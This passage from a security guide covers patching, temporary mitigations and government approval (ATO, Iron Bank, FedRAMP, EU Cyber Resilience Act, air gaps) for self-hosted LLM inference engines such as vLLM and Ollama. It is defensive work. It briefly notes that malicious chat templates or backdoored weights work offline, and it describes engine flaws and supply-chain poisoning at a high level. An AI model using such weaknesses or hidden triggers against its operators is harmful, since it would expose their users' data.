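When the administrators skip the cooldown, they should do so only for the package with the flaw. They should leave the other pins in the lock file unchanged, so that an urgent engine upgrade doesn't bring in twenty new libraries. They should install the exact version the advisory names and confirm that version in the CVE record or another source outside the project, because an attacker who controls a project can also write an advisory. Comparing the new version's file list with the old version's takes a few minutes and would have revealed the startup files in LiteLLM's October release.

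### When there is no patch

Administrators may know about a flaw for months before a fix exists. The vuln.today listing *ZDI-CAN-30979* (2026) announced on 22 May that someone had reported a flaw in llama.cpp and that the project had until 19 September to fix it. The listing gave a moderate severity score but no details, so administrators couldn't tell which feature to switch off. However, administrators can usually choose a temporary measure from a flaw's description.

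Switching off the vulnerable feature is the most reliable option. For the sleep-mode flaws, this means starting llama.cpp's server without `--sleep-idle-seconds`, as OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-43631* recommends. The model then stays in GPU memory, so an office that runs several models on one GPU has to do without some of them. Operators who have used this flag should look for crashes shortly after idle periods, which Tokarev and Itach consider a possible sign of an attack.

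**Blocking the address or port** works when the feature can't be switched off. According to the official record for Bleeding Llama, operators should require a login at a proxy for `/api/create` and `/api/push`. Ordinary users can still chat with models and don't need to create or upload them.

**Blocking outgoing connections** stops the last step of an attack, because an Ollama server that can't reach a foreign registry can't push the stolen memory to it. The agency's servers already have this protection, which would have worked during the 68 days when nobody outside knew about the flaw.

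An operator can apply a patch written by someone other than the maintainers, such as those Cyera published for the five unfixed llama.cpp flaws. Before using the patch, someone who can read C++ should check every changed line, apply the patch to a specific version of the source code, build the program on a clean machine and test that it still works. The operator then has to reapply the patch at every upgrade until the project releases its own fix. The agency's two administrators couldn't do this responsibly, and should switch off the affected feature or use another engine.

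Temporary measures tend to disappear, for example when someone rebuilds the proxy from an old configuration or an upgrade renames an option. Administrators should write down each measure with the flaw it covers, the person responsible and a review date, and repeat the test request after every restart.

### When the patch causes the outage

Patches can also break systems. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency uses for classified communication went offline. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on urgent patches to fix flaws in the programming language PHP, after which some systems did "not come back up". The agency cited "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true, since organisations often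 install patches during scheduled maintenance, but the public can't check either.

The same month, a failed server upgrade interrupted Microsoft's email and office services. The company traced part of the problem to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. A few days of testing might not have found this defect, which took months to appear. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) cites experts who warn that rushed patches can fail because they change core systems. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in the month of the outage, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

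Automatic updates save time, but attackers can target them. Indusface describes two flaws in Ollama's Windows updater that were unfixed as of May 2026. The updater didn't verify the signature of the program it downloaded, so an attacker who controlled the update server could install anything. Indusface recommended disabling automatic updates until there was a fix, which meant employees with Ollama on their Windows laptops had to remember to upgrade by hand.

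The agency has two identical servers, which makes upgrades much safer:

1. Tell the gateway to send all requests to server B.
2. Upgrade server A, start the model, and send it a fixed set of about 20 test letters. Compare the summaries and response times with the previous version's.
3. Send a few users to server A for an hour, or for a day if the update is routine.
4. Upgrade server B in the same way.

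The service runs at half capacity during the switch, so a routine update is best done when traffic is low. The administrators should keep the old container image and its lock file so that they can roll back within minutes. Rolling back also restores the old flaw, which is another reason to leave the temporary measure in place until both servers have run normally for a few days.

A server that nobody has restarted for six months may fail to start for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as an expired certificate or a setting changed by hand. If administrators restart each server during the monthly update, they find such problems before an emergency.

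### Measuring the process

A reviewer can judge the agency's patching by four times, measured separately:

| Measure | From | To | Target for an urgent flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Publication of the advisory | An administrator reads it | 4 hours |
| Decide | Reading the advisory | A written decision, and a temporary measure if needed | 2 hours |
| Deploy | The decision | The last affected server runs the fix | 24 hours |
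| Confirm | The last restart | Somebody has checked every running copy | 1 hour |

The targets are suggestions for an office of this size. The separate times are useful because they show where the delay is. Suppose a project publishes an urgent advisory on Friday at 18:00 and an administrator reads it on Monday at 9:00. Deciding takes three hours, deploying five and confirming one:

63 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 72 hours.

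An alert that reached somebody within an hour would save 62 hours, compared with two and a half hours from working twice as fast on the deployment.

To get such alerts, the agency can subscribe to the security advisories of each project it uses and have a program compare its SBOM with the OSV database every few hours. The program should send a text message only for packages that outsiders or users can reach, because more than 300 new CVEs appear each day and people stop reading alerts that rarely matter. Two administrators can't be on call every weekend, but caseworkers don't summarise letters on Sundays, so the agency can shut down the gateway from Friday evening to Monday morning unless someone has scheduled a large job. This costs nothing and removes most of the 63 hours of exposure to attacks through the gateway.

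A process that started before an upgrade keeps running the old code until someone restarts it, so administrators confirming an upgrade have to check the version of the running program, not just the installed package. On the server, they can do this through vLLM's `/version` endpoint or with `ollama --version` for Ollama. For containers, they should compare the digest of the running image with that of the approved one.

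Version numbers can also mislead. A vendor-supported build may contain a fix but keep the engine's old version number, so a scanner reports a flaw that is no longer there. The vendor's advisory lists the repaired builds. A scanner can also miss a flaw when a program contains a hidden copy of the faulty code. Ollama and desktop programs such as LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All all build on llama.cpp, so an office can have several versions of it without ever installing llama.cpp itself.

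To test the process, the reviewer can choose three advisories from the past six months, one of them for a library rather than the engine. For each advisory, the administrators should be able to produce the four times from tickets and logs and show why they treated it as urgent or routine. "We weren't affected" is a good answer if a test request supports it. The reviewer should also ask for the date of the last routine update, since an agency that hasn't installed one for three months has probably missed fixes that never had an advisory.

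## Getting approval in government and regulated organisations

In most governments, a named official has to approve a system before it handles real data. That official usually expects a supplier who can answer questions, sign declarations and promise fixes. Upstream vLLM has no such supplier, so an organisation that wants to use it has to produce the evidence itself.

### What the official decides

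US federal agencies call this approval an authority to operate (ATO). The authorising official doesn't certify that the software is free of flaws, but decides whether the agency can accept the risk that remains. Under NIST's risk framework, the process runs roughly like this:

1. The system's owner rates the harm from a leak, a falsified record or an outage as low, moderate or high. A service that summarises citizens' letters would probably be moderate.
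2. The rating selects a baseline from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. The moderate baseline has 287 controls, counting enhancements.
3. The owner adapts the list to the system, puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
4. An assessor tests the controls and reports which ones fail.
5. The owner gives each failure a deadline and a responsible person.
6. The official approves the system, approves it with conditions, or refuses.

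An authority to operate (ATO) covers one system in one setting, so nobody can get an ATO for vLLM in general. A second agency can reuse much of the first one's evidence, but its own official has to decide whether to grant an ATO.

SA-22 is awkward for community software because it requires the owner to replace components that their developer no longer supports, or to arrange other support. vLLM's maintainers release security fixes only in new versions, so a version that an agency froze when it applied for approval may be out of support before the official signs. The owner can buy a supported build or commit to regular upgrades. The owner can also name staff who can repair the engine themselves, but that option isn't credible for the agency.

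SC-4 requires the system to prevent users from getting each other's data through shared resources. Assessors usually look for the operating system's separation between accounts, which doesn't exist inside an inference engine's KV cache. An assessor who has never seen such an engine could mark this control as passed without testing it.

Banks and insurers have similar processes under other names. Under the EU's financial-sector rules, known as DORA, they keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. An engine downloaded from GitHub comes without a supplier contract, so it won't appear in that register, and a supervisor has to look for it in the software inventory.

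Getting an ATO often takes months. The US Army is trying to shorten this with Project Gatekeeper, which went live on 23 October 2026. Mitchell (2026) reports in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that vendors can submit code to the Army's own test pipeline before they have a contract, and learn almost immediately what they need to correct. For now, they need a Defense Department access card. Gatekeeper should help a company that sells a product built on vLLM, but nobody in a community project has an obvious reason to submit its code. Code tests also can't show whether the operator later opens the wrong port.

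### Iron Bank

Officials often prefer software from a repository that somebody has already checked. The Defense Department's repository, Iron Bank, holds hardened container images, which have fewer unnecessary programs and stricter settings than ordinary ones. The hardening rules come from the department's *DevSecOps Enterprise Container Hardening Guide*. According to the summary in Ecosyste.ms' *poc container hardening*, contributors start from an approved base image, list every outside component, scan the result with several tools, justify each flaw they leave in place, and build with restricted network access.

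According to *Iron Bank*, an unofficial guide, contributors supply build instructions and a manifest with the location and hash of each file, rather than uploading finished images, and Iron Bank's pipeline rebuilds the image every night. Each rebuild can pick up newer system libraries, but the hash fixes the engine's version until somebody edits the manifest.

Iron Bank labels each project to show whether a vendor or Iron Bank's own hardening team maintains the image. An official should check this label first, because it shows who is supposed to fix the image.

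Public records show at least two model servers in Iron Bank. Iron Bank's *chore(findings): opensource/triton-inference-server/server* lists 170 new findings for Triton 24.12, the December 2024 version. The list is undated, but its newest CVEs suggest it dates from about September 2025. NVIDIA's *Triton Inference Server Release Notes* show that Triton had reached version 25.06, six monthly releases after 24.12, by mid-2025.

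The scanners' 170 findings cover only 38 different CVEs and two Ubuntu notices, all rated low or medium, because the same flaws were counted many times. One flaw in a package that Ubuntu splits into eight parts produces eight findings, or nine if a second scanner reports it too. Binutils, a set of tools for building programs, accounts for 121 of the findings. If nothing in the image needs those tools, removing them would clear 71% of the list.

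None of the findings concerns Triton's own code. Researchers had published a chain of Triton flaws in August 2025 that let outsiders take over a server, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07. An earlier list may have included those flaws, but scanners also recognise operating-system packages much more reliably than programs compiled from source. Even when every finding has a justification beside it, an official still has to ask which flaws are known in Triton itself.

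Iron Bank's *chore(findings): shadowsedge/shadowllama/ollama* lists 157 findings for Ollama 0.11.11 and includes a warning that the image's base layer has reached end of life. One finding is critical, a flaw in Go's standard library. Its estimated likelihood of exploitation is 0.013%, compared with 7.1% for a curl flaw rated low. Under a rule that only critical findings block approval, the Go flaw would block the image but the curl flaw would not. Ollama 0.11.11 also lacks the fix for Bleeding Llama.

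Hardening can also break an engine. A user told Iron Bank that its Triton image failed at startup because the GPU driver was older than the CUDA version in the image. NVIDIA's own image started on the same machine. The agency should test a hardened image on its own GPUs before writing it into the security plan.

### How old the other approved images are

Several companies sell images for government use, often labelled STIG or FIPS. A STIG is a Defense Department checklist of secure settings for a product such as an operating system. FIPS 140 is a US standard for cryptography, and a FIPS image uses encryption libraries that a laboratory has tested against that standard. Neither label covers the code that runs the model.

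NVIDIA offers a "government ready" Triton image, based on version 26.03, with both. NVIDIA publishes a new branch every six months and supports the old one for three more, so customers must upgrade within nine months of a branch's release. Red Hat supplies a STIG-hardened base image that others, including NVIDIA, build on.

Chainguard, a company that rebuilds open-source software, had FIPS images of vLLM at version 0.23.0 in June 2026. A later scan, Chainguard's *vllm-openai-fips*, shows version 0.29.0 with at least four open medium-rated flaws in vLLM itself. If this is still Chainguard's newest image, it is three versions, or about six weeks, behind upstream, which is a short delay for a hardened image.

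Other images are much further behind. A scan from about May 2026 shows that Chainguard's FIPS image of Triton, *tritonserver-vllm-backend-fips*, contained vLLM 0.14.1, which still had the custom-code flaw CVE-2026-27893. SUSE's image is even older. Its Rancher listing, *vllm-openai:0.13.0-5.3*, shows it as signed and attested but also lists a critical vLLM flaw that version 0.14.1 fixes.

| Image | Engine version | What the version lacks |
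|---|---|---|
| Triton from Iron Bank, about September 2025 | Triton 24.12 | At least six monthly releases |
| Ollama from Iron Bank, about September 2025 | Ollama 0.11.11 | The February 2026 fix for Bleeding Llama |
| Government-ready Triton from NVIDIA, 2026 | Triton 26.03 | Features added since March |
| FIPS vLLM from Chainguard, late 2026 | vLLM 0.29.0 | About three upstream releases |
| FIPS Triton with vLLM from Chainguard, about May 2026 | vLLM 0.14.1 | The custom-code fix in 0.18.0 |
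| SUSE image from Rancher, 2026 | vLLM 0.13.0 | A critical fix in 0.14.1 |

The suppliers may have replaced these images since they were examined. An administrator can check the current image in a few minutes by reading the engine's version inside it and comparing that version with the project's and the vendor's advisories.

### Cloud authorisation

FedRAMP is the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. *New FedRAMP 20x Launched to Provide Better Cloud Certification* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme finalised the rules for a faster process, called 20x, in June 2026. Providers now show measured results for a set of security indicators instead of writing long descriptions.

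FedRAMP 20x has classes from A, the entry level, to D, which corresponds to the old "high". *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, was the first to get full certification in Class C, roughly the old "moderate". Seven services had Class A by early November. Another 12 had Class B and about 14, including ChatGPT, had Class C, but all of these were pilot certifications from before the final rules. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

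An agency that uses one of these services gets a certified provider and doesn't have to maintain an engine. But if it rents GPU machines in a certified cloud and installs vLLM on them, the certification covers only the provider's buildings, staff and virtual machines. The agency still has to secure vLLM, the model and the gateway. Sales material may accurately describe such a setup as "running on a FedRAMP cloud" even though the certification doesn't cover those three parts.

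### What official guidance asks of operators

The official document closest to the agency's situation is still *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and partners from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that run somebody else's AI on their own premises or in a private cloud. Its advice includes inspecting imported models in a separate zone, verifying hashes, using hardened containers or virtual machines, restricting access to the weights, and patching. The guidance is not binding and predates most of the flaws and attacks of 2025 and 2026. In May 2025, several of the same agencies published a guide to protecting the data used to train and run AI systems.

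NIST published the final version of SP 800-218A, its secure-development profile for generative AI, in July 2024. The profile covers building and training models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating them. An agency can use it when fine-tuning a model on its own case files. If the agency only runs a downloaded model, the profile can still help it decide what to ask the model's publisher.

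NIST has also been working on control overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* lists use cases for generative AI, predictive AI, agents and AI developers. The overlays could help an assessor apply a control such as SC-4 to an engine. But the *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (January 2026) was still only an outline, and it covered predictive AI, which scores or classifies. An agency that runs a chat model should check whether NIST has since published the generative overlay. Until NIST does, the agency has to write its own interpretation of each control. Even a finished overlay would be voluntary, since NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few of its suggestions as they like.

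A broader NIST draft, the Cyber AI Profile, relates AI to general cybersecurity planning. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider the profile when writing its own new AI security requirement.

US federal agencies no longer have to collect a form in which software producers attest to secure development. The White House budget director rescinded the requirement, in place since 2022, on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) called it burdensome and made each agency's head responsible for deciding what assurance to demand. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software. They may keep using the form and may write contracts that let them request a software bill of materials (SBOM). For cloud platforms, Vought advises asking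 for an SBOM of the system as it runs. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to a separate approach in each agency.

This change had little effect on upstream vLLM, because the old form exempted open-source software that an agency obtained directly, so vLLM's maintainers never had to sign it. The change matters more for supported builds, where an agency now has to ask in the contract for evidence it used to receive automatically. An agency can generate an SBOM for upstream software itself, but only the maintainers can promise that they work securely.

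CISA published advice on open-source software for federal agencies in July 2026. According to *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026), the advice covers patching, risk assessments and taking part in projects responsibly. Taking part is worth considering for a large ministry, because staff who contribute to vLLM get to know the code and the people who would have to fix it.

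### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates hardware and software that businesses supply on the EU market. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name, even for free. An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. Individual contributors are neither manufacturers nor stewards.

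Red Hat is a manufacturer for its build of vLLM. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts the upstream project, is probably a steward. Ollama is probably a manufacturer because it sells a hosted service through its free program. The agency is not a manufacturer because it runs the engine for its own staff and does not supply it to anyone else.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw in their product once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. The first two deadlines also apply to severe incidents, which include attacks that could put malicious code into a product, as happened to LiteLLM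 in October.

Only flaws known to have been exploited trigger a report. CISA knew of no attacks using Bleeding Llama when Echo published it in May 2026, so this duty wouldn't have shortened the 68 days between the fix and the CVE even if it had already applied. The agency can't rely on these reports to learn about new flaws.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Suppose a company sells hospitals a GPU server with vLLM and a chat page already installed. It is then responsible for the whole product, including code that it never wrote:

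- It may not sell the product with known exploitable flaws, and the default settings must be secure.
- It has to check the components it builds in and keep an SBOM of at least the direct dependencies.
- If it finds a flaw in vLLM, it must tell the vLLM project and share any fix it has written.
- It must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for less time, and tell buyers the month in which support ends.

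Over five years, upstream vLLM would publish about 130 versions at one release every two weeks. Red Hat supports some releases for 18 months, so a company that built on them would have to move to a newer release at least three times. If hospitals can't easily replace their GPUs, those newer releases would also need to support the existing ones. Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

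Stewards have lighter duties, such as maintaining a written security policy and cooperating with authorities, and the act exempts them from fines. The exemption is sensible, because a foundation that faced fines for free software might stop hosting it. But these lighter duties give an organisation that installs upstream vLLM no more of a guarantee than before.

### Networks with no outside connection

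Some organisations keep their most sensitive systems on a disconnected network, often called air-gapped. Nobody can scan it from the internet, and malware inside can't contact the attacker. Vendors advertise this, as in *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments* (Lyons-Burt, 2026), an interview with a company that sells to agencies. Isolation does stop many of the attacks described earlier. The LiteLLM malware could still have searched a disconnected machine for passwords, but it couldn't have sent them anywhere or fetched new commands.

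The network still needs software, models and fixes, and each of them is a way in. A careful transfer has these steps:

1. On a connected machine, an administrator collects everything the update needs: container images, Python packages with their dependencies, operating-system updates, the GPU driver and the model files. One missing package can cost a whole extra transfer.
2. The administrator checks hashes and signatures while the internet is still available. Some newer signatures rely on an online log, so the bundle has to include the proof from that log if anyone is to check them again inside.
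3. A second person scans the bundle, compares it with the approved list, and signs a list of all its hashes.
4. They copy it to a new disk, or send it through a data diode, a device that physically allows data to flow in only one direction.
5. A receiving machine inside checks the signature and every hash, then puts the files on the internal mirror.
6. The administrators install from that mirror on a test server first.

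Tools such as Zarf pack the images and dependencies of an application into one file for this purpose. The size is manageable. SUSE's vLLM image takes 5.7 GB, and the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 140 GB. Over a diode at one gigabit per second, the transfer needs

(140 + 5.7) × 8 / 1 ≈ 1,170 seconds,

or about 20 minutes. The receiver can't ask a diode to repeat lost data, so the sender usually transmits everything more than once.

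Approving an update takes much longer than copying it. If the organisation closes a bundle of updates on the first of every month and needs ten days to check and test it, a fix published just before the deadline arrives after 10 days and one published just after it arrives after about 40. The average delay is 25 days, in which vLLM's developers merge about 1,600 changes at the rate Luu counted in June. The organisation therefore needs a separate, faster route for urgent fixes and should practise using it. It also has to bring in updates to the vulnerability database, because a scanner with a three-month-old database will miss vulnerabilities added since then.

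Isolation does not protect against a malicious model file that passes the checks, because hidden instructions in a chat template and weights trained to misbehave work just as well offline. Removable disks can also carry ordinary malware. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached Iranian nuclear equipment on disconnected networks through USB drives.

An air gap does not stop insiders, who already have access to the isolated network. A colleague who wants to know who is under investigation can measure response times on a disconnected server just as easily as on a connected one, perhaps more easily because there is less traffic. People also tend to leave out passwords and encryption on an isolated network because they assume nobody can get in.

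A narrow connection may be a better compromise for most organisations. GWDG, the computing centre of the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, offers researchers a chat service that runs open-weight models with vLLM on its supercomputing cluster. The web page runs on a machine outside the cluster and connects to it with an SSH key that can start only one fixed program, so someone who steals the key doesn't get a command line. The centre can still update vLLM over the network.

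The agency doesn't need a disconnected network, because blocking outgoing connections gives it most of the benefit and still lets a fix arrive the same day. A disconnected network makes sense for classified material, where a leak would be far worse than waiting a month for a fix.

### Rules about where software comes from

Some public bodies restrict software from certain countries, mostly China and Russia. Such a rule could exclude LMDeploy, which comes from a laboratory in Shanghai.

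One argument for these rules is that governments can put legal pressure on software developers. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to a ministry within two days. If this requirement applies to a Chinese inference engine, the government may learn of a flaw weeks before foreign users can install a fix. A government might also press a maintainer to add a subtle flaw. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Nelson, 2026) argues that software ecosystems are strategic infrastructure but hardly appear in national security risk assessments.

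The argument against country-of-origin rules is that an open-source project rarely comes from one country. vLLM began in California and takes changes from hundreds of people around the world, so it would be impossible to apply a ban on code by Chinese contributors. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed about a dozen people with Russian links from its list of maintainers because of sanctions, but their code stayed in the kernel. Attackers can also lie about who they are. The person who planted a backdoor in the compression library xz, discovered in 2024, had spent about two years earning the project's trust under a name that was probably false. Software from an American company can be compromised too, as when attackers poisoned San Francisco-based LiteLLM twice in 2026.

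The case for restricting software by country of origin depends on whether the rule covers hosted services, model weights or engine code. The case is clearest for hosted services, because prompts travel to the provider and come under its country's laws. Australia banned DeepSeek's apps and web services from government devices in February 2025. Weights that run on an agency's own server send nothing back, but nobody can read them for hidden behaviour as they can read code. Engine code is public, and an organisation can build it from a fixed version, so its origin should matter less than who can publish a release and how quickly anyone answers security reports. SGLang's maintainers, for example, gave reason for caution when they didn't answer CERT/CC.

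Even a system hosted domestically can depend on software maintained abroad. The French government's digital directorate runs Albert API, a shared service that gives public bodies access to language models, partly to reduce dependence on foreign providers. The service uses vLLM, which is a reasonable choice because France can keep running the code if its foreign maintainers stop maintaining it, but someone in France would then have to be able to repair it.

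### The agency's evidence file

At the agency with 300 staff, the official should be able to read the whole case in an afternoon. The table gives the relevant SP 800-53 control for readers who use the US catalogue.

| The official's question | What the agency files | Control | Renew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the service do? | A diagram, the types of data, and a list of features that are off, with test requests | CM-7 | When a feature changes |
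| Who fixes the engine? | The contract for the supported build, its end date, and the names of both administrators | SA-22 | Three months before support ends |
| What is installed? | The lock file, image digests and SBOM | CM-8 | At every upgrade |
| Is this the approved model? | Its source, revision and hashes, and the results of the isolated test | SI-7 | With every new model |
| Who can connect? | Port scans from the internet, an employee's computer, the gateway and an administrator's computer | SC-7 | After upgrades and network changes |
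| Can users see each other's text? | The timing test between departments, and proof that personnel has its own machine | SC-4 | After engine upgrades |
| What could an intruder do? | Results of the test program in the container, and the alert it caused | AC-6 | When the start command changes |
| How fast do fixes arrive? | The four patching times for three recent advisories | SI-2 | Every three months |
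| What happens after a break-in? | Notes from a practice run, including how long it took to replace every key | IR-4 | Every year |

Each item needs a date, the versions it applies to and the name of the tester. The official can then pick an item at random and ask to see its test repeated. If a test that passed earlier now fails, the official learns more from that than from a complete set of signed forms.

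The file also needs a page on the risks the agency can't rule out: unknown flaws that mix up users' data, hidden behaviour in the weights, and theft of prompts by an attacker inside the engine. With only two administrators, a fix may also have to wait if both are away. The official should explicitly accept or refuse each of these risks. An agency in the EU would attach its data-protection impact assessment here, because the letters contain personal data.

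A sensible approval would last a year, or end earlier if the build is no longer supported. Adding image input, tools or a new group of users would need a fresh decision, because each exposes code or data that nobody has assessed. The approval should cover the procedure and tests for upgrading to new versions of the same engine, so that an urgent fix doesn't have to wait for a meeting to get the official's signature. Administrators should report what they installed afterwards.
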